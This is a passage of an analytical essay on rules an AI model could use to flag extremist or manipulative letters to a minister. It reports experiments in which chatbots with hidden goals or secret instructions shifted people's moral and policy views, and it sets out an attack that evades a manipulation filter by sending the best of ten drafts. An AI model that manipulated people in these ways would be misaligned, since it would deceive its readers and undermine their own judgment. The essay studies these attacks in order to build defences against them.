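The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, published in March of that year, combines both tests. It covers the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to do any of the following:

1. destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms;
2. undermine or replace the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy;
3. deliberately create a "permissive environment" in which others can do either.

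Departments use the definition to avoid giving extremists a platform, money or legitimacy. It isn't a law, and being an extremist isn't an offence. The definition replaced a much looser one from 2011, which the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg summarised for Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights as vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values.

The new text adds a good deal about conduct. Its examples include excusing violence meant to keep people from voting and trying to change the political system "outside of lawful means". It limits "intolerance" to active repression rather than strong dislike. It also exempts lawful debate, protest and campaigns to change the law.

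A footnote describes parliamentary democracy as including a monarch as head of state, so anyone who wants Britain to become a republic wants to replace part of that system. Republicans fall outside the definition only because the government exempts people who seek constitutional change by democratic means. With that exemption, the second aim is close to a pure test of conduct, which a republican and a monarchist could both accept. The first aim isn't, because the government refers officials to the rights in the Human Rights Act 1998, and both sides of the abortion debate can find a right there to cite.

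Message D passes. Its writer wants the government to abolish power plants and proposes no unlawful way of doing it.

Critics have mostly objected to the definition's breadth. According to Scottish Legal News' *New definition of extremism branded 'dangerous gimmick'*, civil servants worried that a draft was too broad, and Scottish National Party and Green politicians feared that it might cover peaceful campaigning for Scottish independence. Humanists UK's *Extremists 'negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others'* (2024) welcomed some of the final version but called other parts broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. The government assured Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), that the definition would not affect gender-critical campaigners, trans activists, religious conservatives or environmental protest groups. The assurance was presumably sincere,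 but the government wouldn't have needed to name these groups if the wording had clearly excluded them, and a later minister could leave one out.

The Labour government inherited the definition from the Conservatives and is extending its use. In *Protecting What Matters* (March 2026), it promised to embed the definition across departments and publish an annual report on extremism, organised by ideology. It also told universities to watch for "non-violent extremism", including divisive or intolerant narratives that can reasonably be linked to terrorism. Dickinson (2026), in *What the government's Social Cohesion Action Plan means for universities and students*, points out that existing guidance already contained almost the same instruction.

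In November 2026 a journalist published details of an internal Home Office report on "Christian extremism" that draws on the definition. According to Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs*, the report associates this extremism with opposition to liberal views of sexuality and with the belief that immigration and multiculturalism threaten Christianity and traditional values. It also says that Christian nationalism isn't intrinsically extremist, and that support for violence or for overthrowing democracy could mark the difference. Testing for such support is reasonable, but looking for the associated beliefs, which many peaceful people hold, may be easier for a busy official or a piece of software. Jeremiah Igunnubole of Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, objected that wanting to preserve Britain's Christian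 heritage isn't extreme.

Targeting behaviour instead of beliefs doesn't help if the list of behaviours is vague. The Christian Institute's *Govt rebuffs civil service calls to broaden extremism definition* describes a leaked Home Office paper that reportedly recommended focusing on "behaviours" such as conspiracy theories rather than on ideologies. Ministers rejected the idea. Two critics at the think tank Policy Exchange had warned that it would treat parts of normal political debate as extremist.

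### The Russian law

Russia's law on extremism once tied its prohibitions more closely to violence than it does now. *How to Prevent Extremism in Mass Media* (Boudarina, 2002) summarised the original version as prohibiting stirring up social hatred "connected with violence". By October 2020, the ban on inciting social, racial, national or religious strife in *On Countering Extremist Activities* (Russian Federation, 2002) no longer mentioned violence, though some other clauses, such as the one on obstructing elections, still required it.

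The law also prohibits propaganda claiming that people are superior or deficient because of their attitude to religion. Read strictly, this ban might cover passages of scripture, and lawmakers have exempted the Bible, the Quran, the Tanakh and the Kangyur (part of the Tibetan Buddhist canon) by name. Followers of other religions have no such protection for their texts. The British government's list of unaffected groups has the same weakness, because it reassures only the groups on it.

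In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist. No such organisation existed in Russia, and the Justice Ministry hadn't specified whom it meant, according to Meduza's *Russian Justice Ministry bans 'LGBT movement' as 'extremist organization'* (2023). According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), which examined the ruling, the judge conceded that the movement had no registration or unified structure, but accused it of seeking "moral equivalence" between same-sex and heterosexual relationships. He also said it hated tradition and religion and was hostile towards people who disagree. By this reasoning, asking for equal treatment counts as inciting strife against people who would refuse it.

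Courts have since applied the ban to real organisations. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted nine LGBT groups outlawed between March and May 2026. In the case of Parni Plus, a media outlet, the court relied largely on an expert assessment that the outlet belittled "Russian spiritual values" and promoted an alternative hierarchy of values. Leading a banned organisation carries up to 12 years in prison. At least nine people have criminal convictions based on the 2023 ruling, and at least 25 more face charges.

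A group that meets the British definition may lose a grant or a meeting with a minister, while a Russian activist may go to prison. But the British and Russian systems both depend on a list of protected values, and the lists conflict. *Protecting What Matters* describes LGBTQ+ rights as fundamental to British identity, so a letter asking for same-sex marriage would defend protected values in Britain and attack them in Russia. There are good reasons to prefer the British list, but an assistant that applies it is making a viewpoint judgment.

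### Listed by an authority

An assistant can apply the third meaning of "extreme" by checking whether a name is on a list. This rule is the easiest to automate, and both camps would agree on the answer, but whoever keeps the list decides which names count as extreme.

In 2021 a Moscow court put the organisations of Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, in the same legal category as violent groups. Prosecutors had accused them of using liberal slogans as cover for destabilising the country. One of them, the Anti-Corruption Foundation, had become famous by investigating officials' wealth. Navalny died in prison in 2024, but the designation still has effects:

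- In July 2026 a judge fined the anti-war politician Boris Nadezhdin 1,000 rubles for displaying an extremist symbol, which was a photograph of Navalny, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Region Court Fines Nadezhdin $13 for 'Extremist' Navalny Photo* (2026).
- In November the authorities took the founder of a chain of military-gear shops into custody over alleged donations to the foundation, according to Meduza's *Russia charges Moscow military gear retailer with 'financing extremist activity'* (2026).

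A list of extremists can come to include unlikely entries. Meduza's *Russia adds journalist Alexander Nevzorov to federal register of 'terrorists and extremists'* (2026) reports that a Russian court has declared Nevzorov and his wife, Lydia, an "extremist association". SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (2026) notes that the list of extremist organisations includes Facebook and Instagram. It also describes a new fine of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for knowingly searching for extremist material, so the law now covers readers as well as writers. Only one person was known to have faced the charge by the end of 2025.

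Lists in democracies usually have better safeguards, and an office may have a legal duty not to fund a banned group. The assistant can note which government has banned the sender's organisation and under which law, since that is a settled claim. It shouldn't judge the letter by the ban, because a banned group can send an accurate report of a leak. Under a rule based on lists, Message D would pass if it came from a retired engineer but fail if it came from a listed group.

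### What software would mislabel

A classifier that reads one letter at a time can't apply the British government's definition of extremism as intended. Assessors are supposed to look first for the person's intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, usually three or more instances within six months. The government warns that people with no extremist aims may behave in superficially similar ways. One letter from a stranger rarely reveals an intention and can't reveal a pattern, so the classifier has to rely on vocabulary, subject and tone.

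Those features also occur in journalism, history and attempts to fight extremism. In 2017, YouTube's automated search for extremist videos led it to remove thousands that documented atrocities in the Syrian war, including some that activists had posted as evidence. Language models are far better than that system at telling a report of violence from an endorsement of it. But even a model that reads perfectly could flag Message D, because the demand to abolish every large plant resembles a manifesto. It could also pass a recruiter's friendly note about a leak.

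Russian courts show how decision-makers can defer to somebody else's classification. Staff at an Interior Ministry academy wrote the report behind the bans on LGBT groups, according to The Insider, which obtained it. Maxim Olenichev, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told the outlet that judges often do no analysis of their own once a case file contains an expert opinion. An office with hundreds of letters to read could easily treat an extremism score the same way.

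### Recruitment in small steps

The best argument for an extremism rule is that some movements recruit gradually, so no single message looks manipulative. Suppose a young man writes to a group that opposes nuclear power. The group first sends him an accurate account of a leak at a plant. Later it invites him to a private chat, tells him the regulator is corrupt, and advises him to stop discussing the plant with his family because they wouldn't understand. After four months, someone suggests sabotage. A rule against calls for violence catches only the last message, and by then he may trust nobody outside the group.

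*Protecting What Matters* similarly argues that conspiracy theories can lead believers to more radical material and make them more sympathetic to political violence. The Home Affairs Committee describes recruiters who reach children through memes, humour and coded messages. The case for acting early is much stronger when the principal is a child than when they are a minister, whose job includes hearing radical proposals.

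A rule against extreme positions would still be a poor way to act early. Suppose 1,000 people write letters like Message D, and five of them hope to recruit saboteurs. A filter that flags the position will wrongly flag 995 people to catch the five. It will also miss recruiters who start with a moderate letter, as careful ones would.

A rule against extreme positions would also miss people who have no clear position. The man who murdered three children in Southport in 2024 had been referred three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Officials closed each case because he didn't meet the threshold for a terrorism risk. His case supports intervening earlier, but not by checking people's views against a list of ideologies. The committee found that Prevent is receiving more and more cases that involve no ideology.

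A process criterion can address much of the concern if the assistant applies it to a whole correspondence. The assistant would look for senders who conceal which group they belong to, urge the reader to cut off friends or family, insist on secrecy, or threaten anyone who leaves. Supporters and opponents of the plant could agree that these are warning signs, and a tester could run the flip test on entire conversations. The assistant shouldn't treat growing demands alone as a warning sign, because ordinary campaigns also ask people to sign a petition, then donate, then join a march.

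This requires the assistant to store months of messages and connect those from different senders, which is a form of surveillance. A group can also escape it by changing accounts or moving to another app. The principal, or a parent if the principal is a young child, should therefore decide whether to switch it on.

Together with the rule against calls for unlawful violence, such a criterion would catch the young man's recruiters at the third or fourth message instead of the last. It would miss a group that was open about its aims, encouraged him to talk to his family, and still led him in small, honest steps to a view he would have rejected at the start.

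## Writing a rule about where a message leads its reader

Whether that group has wronged the young man seems to depend on where he ends up. If he would have reached the same view given plenty of time and the best arguments on both sides, the group only saved him some effort. If not, it has led him astray, even if it was honest with him. A counterfactual criterion turns this idea into a rule.

Tarsney's version applies to single statements. A version that also covers long conversations comes from a 2021 online exchange between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI risk. The exchange began in the comments on *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which Christiano imagined AI systems running factories, armies and law enforcement that people no longer understood. Dai asked how anyone in such a world would avoid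 messages designed to manipulate them. Christiano answered that automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each was meant to have.

### Why an equally capable filter might be enough

Christiano would have the filter judge a message by its effect on the reader rather than by whether the sender is malicious. The filter would measure how far the message moves the reader from idealised deliberation, the thinking they would do in good conditions. Effects on a reader are hard to predict, but an attacker has to predict them too. Suppose a lobbying firm's AI system drafts many letters to a minister, estimates how each would affect the minister, and sends the most effective. If the minister's AI assistant is as capable as the firm's system, it can make the same estimate when the letter arrives. If the firm can tell that the letter will work for a reason the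 minister wouldn't endorse, so can the assistant. Christiano concludes that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one.

Christiano also gave a simplified version in terms of evidence. Let X be the judgment the minister would reach after ideal deliberation, for example about how much risk from the plant is acceptable. The assistant can't observe X, so it observes X′, the judgment the minister actually reaches after reading the mail, and uses it to form X″, its best guess at X.

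1. The firm sends a letter designed to raise X′, hoping that X″ will rise with it.
2. The assistant knows everything the firm knows, including that the firm sent the letter.
3. The assistant therefore expects the letter to raise X′ whether or not X is high, and it discounts the rise.
4. The firm can't predict that its letter will push X″ up, or down.

The prosecutor in the economists' model faced the same limit, because the judge knew how the investigation worked. But Christiano's argument protects only the assistant's guess. The minister's own judgment has still changed, and the minister decides about the plant.

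Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined ideal deliberation and that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. Dai had raised another doubt in an earlier post. Developers can train a system to manipulate by trial and error because they can easily measure whether the target adopts the belief. Training a defender requires correctly labelled examples of manipulation and useful discussion, and it's unclear how to tell the two apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and they could measure the gain because participants reported their agreement on a scale. No similar scale measures whether an argument misled someone or taught them something. Attackers may therefore improve faster than defenders, even if both start with the same model.

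### A campaign that looks like a conversation

Christiano's filter has an obvious response to many attacks. If a letter relies on a false claim, the assistant explains the error. If it contains a threat, the assistant helps the minister follow their preferred policy on threats.

Dai had a different attack in mind, in which someone tells an AI system to correspond with Christiano in their name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believes a certain moral theory and starts spreading it to friends. The system avoids anything a filter might flag, so each message looks like part of an ordinary discussion about ethics. Dai asked how the filter would tell this campaign from a real discussion, and what sentence it would show the reader.

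The campaign may well contain a philosophical error, which an assistant can't check against a record as it could a death toll. To check an argument that people born in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, it would need to know which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to true conclusions, and nobody has settled that. The assistant could correctly predict that the argument will persuade the minister without knowing whether the minister should accept it.

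Making the filter more suspicious doesn't solve this. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people can consult AI auditors trained to be sceptical, but the auditors always report a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms people understand. A minister would be in much the same position if an assistant warned of an unspecified flaw in a moral argument.

A small experiment suggests that conversations like this can work. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency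 if someone's first rating was above five, and for strictness if it was below five. Where it urged strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it urged leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts didn't change significantly, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even if they are right, the experiment can't show which participants the chatbot misled. Someone who came to judge the manager more harshly may have given in to clever pressure or thought properly about nepotism for the first time.

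### The best of ten messages

In Christiano's simplest model of Dai's attack, the attacker's system drafts several things that a person might naturally say and sends the one that most raises the reader's confidence in the chosen theory. No single message is odd, since any of the drafts could have come from an honest correspondent. The attacker manipulates only by choosing among them, and the effects add up over a long conversation.

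Suppose, for illustration, that honest messages about the theory are as likely to lower the reader's confidence as to raise it, and that their effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker drafts ten messages and sends the most effective. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper about rankings of AI models, includes a short proof that the best of several random draws is higher on average than a single draw, as long as the draws vary at all. The best of ten draws from this bell curve averages about 1.5.

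One message of that strength is unremarkable, since about one honest message in sixteen has at least as large an effect. But the attacker repeats the trick twenty times:

- Twenty selected messages have a total effect of about 20 × 1.54 ≈ 31.
- Twenty honest messages have a total effect of about zero, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5.

A total of 31 is almost seven standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Christiano expected a capable filter to notice this kind of pattern after a few messages and treat further ones as especially harmful.

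Christiano then conceded that the filter can compare how persuasive two messages are, but can't determine whether a message is surprisingly persuasive or whether sensible discussion leads towards the theory. The attacker saw all ten drafts, while the filter receives only the one that was sent. In the example, 31 is suspicious only because honest discussion is known to average zero. If the theory is right and there are plenty of good arguments for it, honest messages might average 1.5 each, and twenty of them would also total about 31.

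Statisticians face a similar problem when they compare many predictive models and pick the one with the best score. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows how to estimate the score the winner would get through luck alone, using the number of models compared and assuming that none is truly better than a baseline. This method won't work for the filter, because the number of drafts the attacker threw away is unknown. It would also require assuming that the theory is no better than its rivals, which is what the reader is trying to find out.

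Selected messages also vary less in strength than honest ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 instead of 1 in this example. A filter might detect this difference if it had a measure of how much honest messages vary, but an attacker could hide it by sending a weak message now and then.

The filter could also draft ten messages and compare them with the one it received. This works if the filter has as much information about the subject as an honest sender would. Christiano suggested that the problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the reader's side doesn't, or when the reader has good reason to defer to a discussion that includes others. This limits when the attack can work, but those are also the main reasons for a minister to read letters, since residents near the plant know things that the minister's office doesn't.

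### Flagging what a person would be unlikely to say

Dai had considered a filter that models the sender instead. Christiano's assistant would keep a model of what Dai might naturally say. If Dai said something improbable, the assistant would treat it as a sign that someone else's AI system had corrupted Dai's thinking and was now reaching Christiano through Dai. This filter would compare a message with the sender's expected views rather than with the majority's, as a rule against extreme positions does. Because people change their minds, the model would also have to predict those changes.

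Dai pointed out that this would discourage honest senders. Suppose Dai thinks for a month and reaches a conclusion that the model didn't predict. Dai's own assistant warns that mentioning the conclusion will make Christiano's assistant more suspicious and more likely to block the message, and asks whether Dai still wants to send it. Many people would decide not to. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict and let through than on what people work out. If the models started out poor, they would also be hard to fix, because nobody could distinguish a person proposing an improvement from a person trying to corrupt them.

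The minister would lose some of the most useful letters. Suppose an engineer who has defended the plant for thirty years writes to say that it should close. This filter would flag the letter because the engineer's change of mind was so unlikely. It would be just as likely to flag a letter from a veteran campaigner who came round to nuclear power, so it favours neither camp but is biased against people who change sides.

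Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, in which a filter would look for the actual reason a message would mislead. He accepted that against Dai's attack his own proposal would end up looking much like Dai's. He also suggested that people could postpone hard moral questions until the dangerous period was over, and meanwhile tell their assistants not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their assistants not to interfere. Postponement doesn't help a minister who has to decide about the plant this year, though it might suit questions about the distant future.

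### What the reader would have come to think anyway

A more modest baseline is how the reader's views would have changed without the influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on sites such as YouTube. The researchers pointed out that a system rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. They wanted to compare those changes with "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes that would occur in users who could see and absorb everything available and fully controlled how their own tastes developed. Such users don't exist, so the researchers substituted users who receive random recommendations.

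Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. A system trained for long-term engagement drove these users' tastes towards a single spot. When the researchers penalised it for moving tastes away from the users' initial preferences and from the natural shifts, its engagement score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the users' tastes stayed much closer to both baselines. The researchers treated natural shifts as probably safe, though not necessarily good, and a departure from them as a reason to investigate. They also warned that real people's preferences would change in more complicated ways.

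For the minister, the equivalent of random recommendations is twenty letters drawn by lot. The assistant could estimate what the minister would think after reading those, and flag letters that would lead to a different view. Supporters and opponents of the plant could both accept a lottery. But a group that flooded the office with letters would move the baseline towards its own position. The rule would also flag a letter reporting a fault that no other letter mentions, because it would change the minister's view so much, and the minister ought to read it for that same reason.

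### Choosing which version of the reader decides

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which version of a person should judge the result when an AI system can change what that person wants. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing +100. If every showing counts at the score Bob gives it at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the system does best by converting him. If the original Bob scores everything, the system does best by leaving him alone. But under this second rule, if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would do best by keeping him one.

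Most people feel sure that the unconverted Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that this confidence comes from the story, not the mathematics. The same influence, with the same numbers, can look desirable if the system instead plays Bob difficult music, which he hates until he has learned how to listen to it.

One paper compares eight ways of choosing who decides and finds that each either encourages influence people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Five of the eight translate easily into filter rules.

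| Who judges the message | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The reader before any messages arrived | The filter protects whatever the reader believed first |
| The reader after all the messages | Successful manipulation passes, because the reader now approves of it |
| The reader as they would have become without the influence | The filter also resists improvements on that path |
| One version of the reader, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
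| Every version, all of whom must find the message at least as good as no message | Often no message qualifies |

The counterfactual criterion belongs in the fourth row because it treats the reader's ideally reflective self as the correct version. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the same category. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Carroll and colleagues note that choosing the correct version requires taking a stance on values. The rule in the last row avoids that choice, and a few messages would satisfy it. Every version of the minister would probably welcome a correction to a false accident figure, but they would rarely all welcome a moral argument that changes the minister's priorities.

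### Telling drift from progress

Dai feared that people alarmed by persuasive AI would ask their assistants to protect them from value drift, meaning unwanted changes in what they care about. If neither the people nor the assistants could tell drift from philosophical progress, the assistants would protect people's moral mistakes along with their other values.

One response is to go by what people say they value. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes simulated users who state an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and face a decision where honouring it would mean giving up something conventional, such as money. The test checks whether the assistant respects the stated value or steers the user towards the conventional benefit. This approach requires no theory of ideal reflection, but the simulated users aren't reconsidering their values, whereas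 a minister reading letters may be.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure something closer to drift in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude. They count a value judgment as inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own deeper values. Their example is someone who cares about a forest and, while talking to an AI assistant, unconsciously gives in to pressure to put economic needs first. They add "or vice versa", so the definition favours neither side. But a transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, so they looked mainly for conversations that could lead to inauthentic judgments because users were handing moral questions over to the AI. They found severe cases of the problems they studied in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

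Users gave the more worrying conversations better ratings than average, so a reader's approval soon afterwards isn't a reliable sign of progress. Regret may be a better guide. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later felt that "it wasn't me". However, people will feel this regret only if they still hold some of their old values, so someone whose values have changed completely won't feel it.

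Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* addresses the distinction most directly. It argues that people's values really do change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what makes Elsa's case worse. For Ammann, the difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it.

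This criterion concerns process, and a filter could apply parts of it without taking a position on jazz or nuclear power. It also fits the warning signs of gradual recruitment. Ammann admits that it doesn't settle every case. In a third example, a recommender system feeds Finley jazz videos until Finley is obsessed, and Ammann finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Dai's campaign would be even harder to classify, because its target could stop writing back at any time and might feel as much in charge as Daniel did.

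Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have a fixed set of preferences to protect. They review evidence that people form preferences while choosing, using tools and dealing with others, and that even a survey question can change the preference it is meant to measure. They would judge the whole course of a person's changing values by, for example, whether it stays coherent and grounded in evidence and whether the person endorses it on reflection. If they are right, ideal reflection may have more than one possible result. After a year of careful thought, the minister could hold different views depending on which letter came first. A filter that compared messages with the conclusion the minister would reach would have to pick one of those views.

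### Where the viewpoint judgment goes

The counterfactual criterion is worded neutrally, but its verdicts depend on the assistant's prediction of what a fully informed minister would conclude. Suppose the assistant predicts that such a minister would keep the plant open because coal causes more deaths. All four letters urge closure, so each counts as manipulative if it has any success, even Message D with its calm argument and good sources. The twin of Message A passes despite its false figure about blackouts, because it moves the minister towards the predicted conclusion. Predicting closure would reverse all these verdicts, so the criterion fails the flip test whenever the assistant predicts a winner.

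A defender could reply that the assistant is predicting the minister's opinion, not giving its own. That is a good answer for the minister's existing values, since the assistant can apply them without holding them itself. But someone who reflects ideally also gets the facts right, so the assistant has to decide what the facts are, including unsettled ones that an honest fact-checker would leave open.

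The assistant also has to decide what good reflection involves. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate people, but he quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. He already knew that it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something that the description hadn't. Perhaps a minister reflecting ideally would spend a week with families who had fled a reactor accident, in which case Message C supplies a little of what ideal reflection would include. But if ideal reflection means studying accident rates in a quiet room, Message C is a distraction from it. The two camps will disagree, and whoever builds the assistant's model of reflection has to choose between them before any letter arrives. The rule therefore still depends on a viewpoint judgment, made inside a model that the minister is unlikely ever to inspect.

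The criterion is much safer when the reflection is short enough to carry out. If a minister would abandon a belief after learning one checkable fact, the assistant can supply the fact and see whether they do. For a long campaign, it can report the pattern and leave the interpretation to the minister: "This person has written twenty times since March, and after most of the letters you told me you felt more inclined to abolish large power plants." Both camps could check that note against the record. The note doesn't settle whether the letters are misleading or informing the minister, but it gives the minister a reason to read the best counterarguments before the next letter.

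## Building the detector and testing it for bias

Whichever rule the minister's office adopts, software has to apply it to individual letters. Developers usually choose the cues a detector will look for, have people label examples, use the labels to train or instruct a model, count its mistakes, and check whether the mistakes favour one side. A viewpoint judgment can enter at any of these steps, including the check for bias.

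### Choosing the cues

Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed accounts of this work. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, started from the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues had described and consulted outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. They kept eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
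- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means disparaging or scapegoating an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions someone relies on
- raising doubts about someone's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list doesn't name a side, but its definitions leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. An appeal to fear counts if it provokes "excessive" negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger, so a judge needs a view on how dangerous the thing is. Similarly, scapegoating means blaming someone "unfairly". The definition of false urgency, by contrast, is too broad because it doesn't require the urgency to be false. It covers pressing someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, which could include a resident's accurate reminder that the consultation closes on Friday.

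The cue about institutions is the most likely to affect the two camps differently. It covers raising questions about information from bodies such as the news media. If the regulator says the plant is safe, only people who want to close it have to question the regulator. A detector could apply the cue the same way to every letter and still flag mostly letters for closure. If the regulator had condemned the plant, the detector would flag mostly letters for keeping it open.

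An office can discover this before it builds anything by counting how often each cue occurs in a sample of letters from each camp. If a cue is much more common in one camp's letters, the office should ask whether it picks out bad conduct or just disagreement with the official view. The difference alone isn't enough reason to drop the cue, since one camp may really make more threats.

### Whether the cues change minds

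Akbulut and colleagues then measured how often an AI model used the cues and how much it influenced people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model, Gemini 3 Pro, for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards the researchers invited everyone to sign a petition and donate part of their payment. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements.

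The model always had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against the proposal. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative cues. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The policy results were as follows.

| | Told to use cues | Given only a hidden goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
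| Participants already neutral or on that side who became much more committed | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Participants on the other side who switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition for that side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated to that side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model used cues more than three times as often when the researchers asked for them, but no difference in belief or behaviour between the two versions was statistically significant. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did.

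These figures don't show that the cues are harmless. They count honest persuasion along with manipulation, and explicitly telling the model to manipulate sometimes had an effect in the other subjects. In health, 55% of participants who started on the other side switched when the model had this instruction, compared with 41% when it didn't. In finance, existing preferences strengthened more often with the instruction, but people weren't significantly more likely to switch. The researchers checked their detector and counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues explain the results in health and finance.

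The results varied by cue. Participants tended to change their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or doubts about institutions. This evidence is weak because Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they revised the results after finding a data error. The causation could also run backwards, since a model may appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting.

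A separate experiment supports this. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask an AI model for everyday advice, often without knowing that it had a hidden aim, such as selling them something or making them depend on it. The researchers ran several existing tests for manipulation on every conversation. Scores from the tests that looked for manipulative or deceptive tactics barely correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. A general rating of how persuasive the model had been did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. AI models asked to predict the change directly, from the conversation and the person's starting view, reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

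A filter that counts cues therefore measures how a sender behaves, and is a poor measure of how much the letter will sway the minister. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, so a minister may still reasonably want to know about attempts. But the filter can't be relied on to protect the minister from influence. When the model had only a hidden goal, 91% of its policy replies contained no cues to count, yet it changed about as many minds.

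A total score would be especially misleading because it would rank a letter with two appeals to guilt above a letter with one attack on an out-group, although the attack may well influence the reader more. Each cue could be weighted by its effect, but weights that suit one country might not suit another. When Akbulut and colleagues compared how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them, results from India differed significantly from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An office would do better to have the assistant name the cue it found and leave out the total.

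### Whether people agree on the labels

To train and test the detector, a developer needs examples that people have marked as manipulative or not. If people can't agree on how to mark them, the detector has no consistent standard to learn.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, asked five students to label 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants scheme to vote each other out. The students had training and a manual defining each manipulation technique. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43, which is conventionally considered "moderate" (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect). The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. To judge those, a reader often has to know whether the accusation is true or the innocence real, which may not be clear from a transcript.

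Subtle manipulation produces less agreement. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, put questions to a small AI model, with and without instructions to manipulate the user in one of thirteen ways. For 130 of the questions, three people compared the replies and picked the most and least manipulative. They judged the manipulated reply worse than the plain one 72% of the time, so as a group they noticed something. But two people who answered at random, each with the same 72% leaning, would agree with each other this often:

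0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60

The actual rate was 0.59. People could tell that the manipulated replies were worse on average, but they agreed about individual replies no more than chance would predict. This is a problem for a filter, which has to classify individual letters.

On questions that didn't end in a tie, the majority view of the three people matched an AI judge 84% of the time, compared with 77% expected by chance, so there was some shared judgment. But Eshuijs and colleagues dropped four of the thirteen kinds of manipulation from their main test, because the plain replies often had the same fault or the manipulation was too subtle to distinguish the two. One of the four was exaggerating or playing down risks, which each camp in the nuclear dispute accuses the other of doing.

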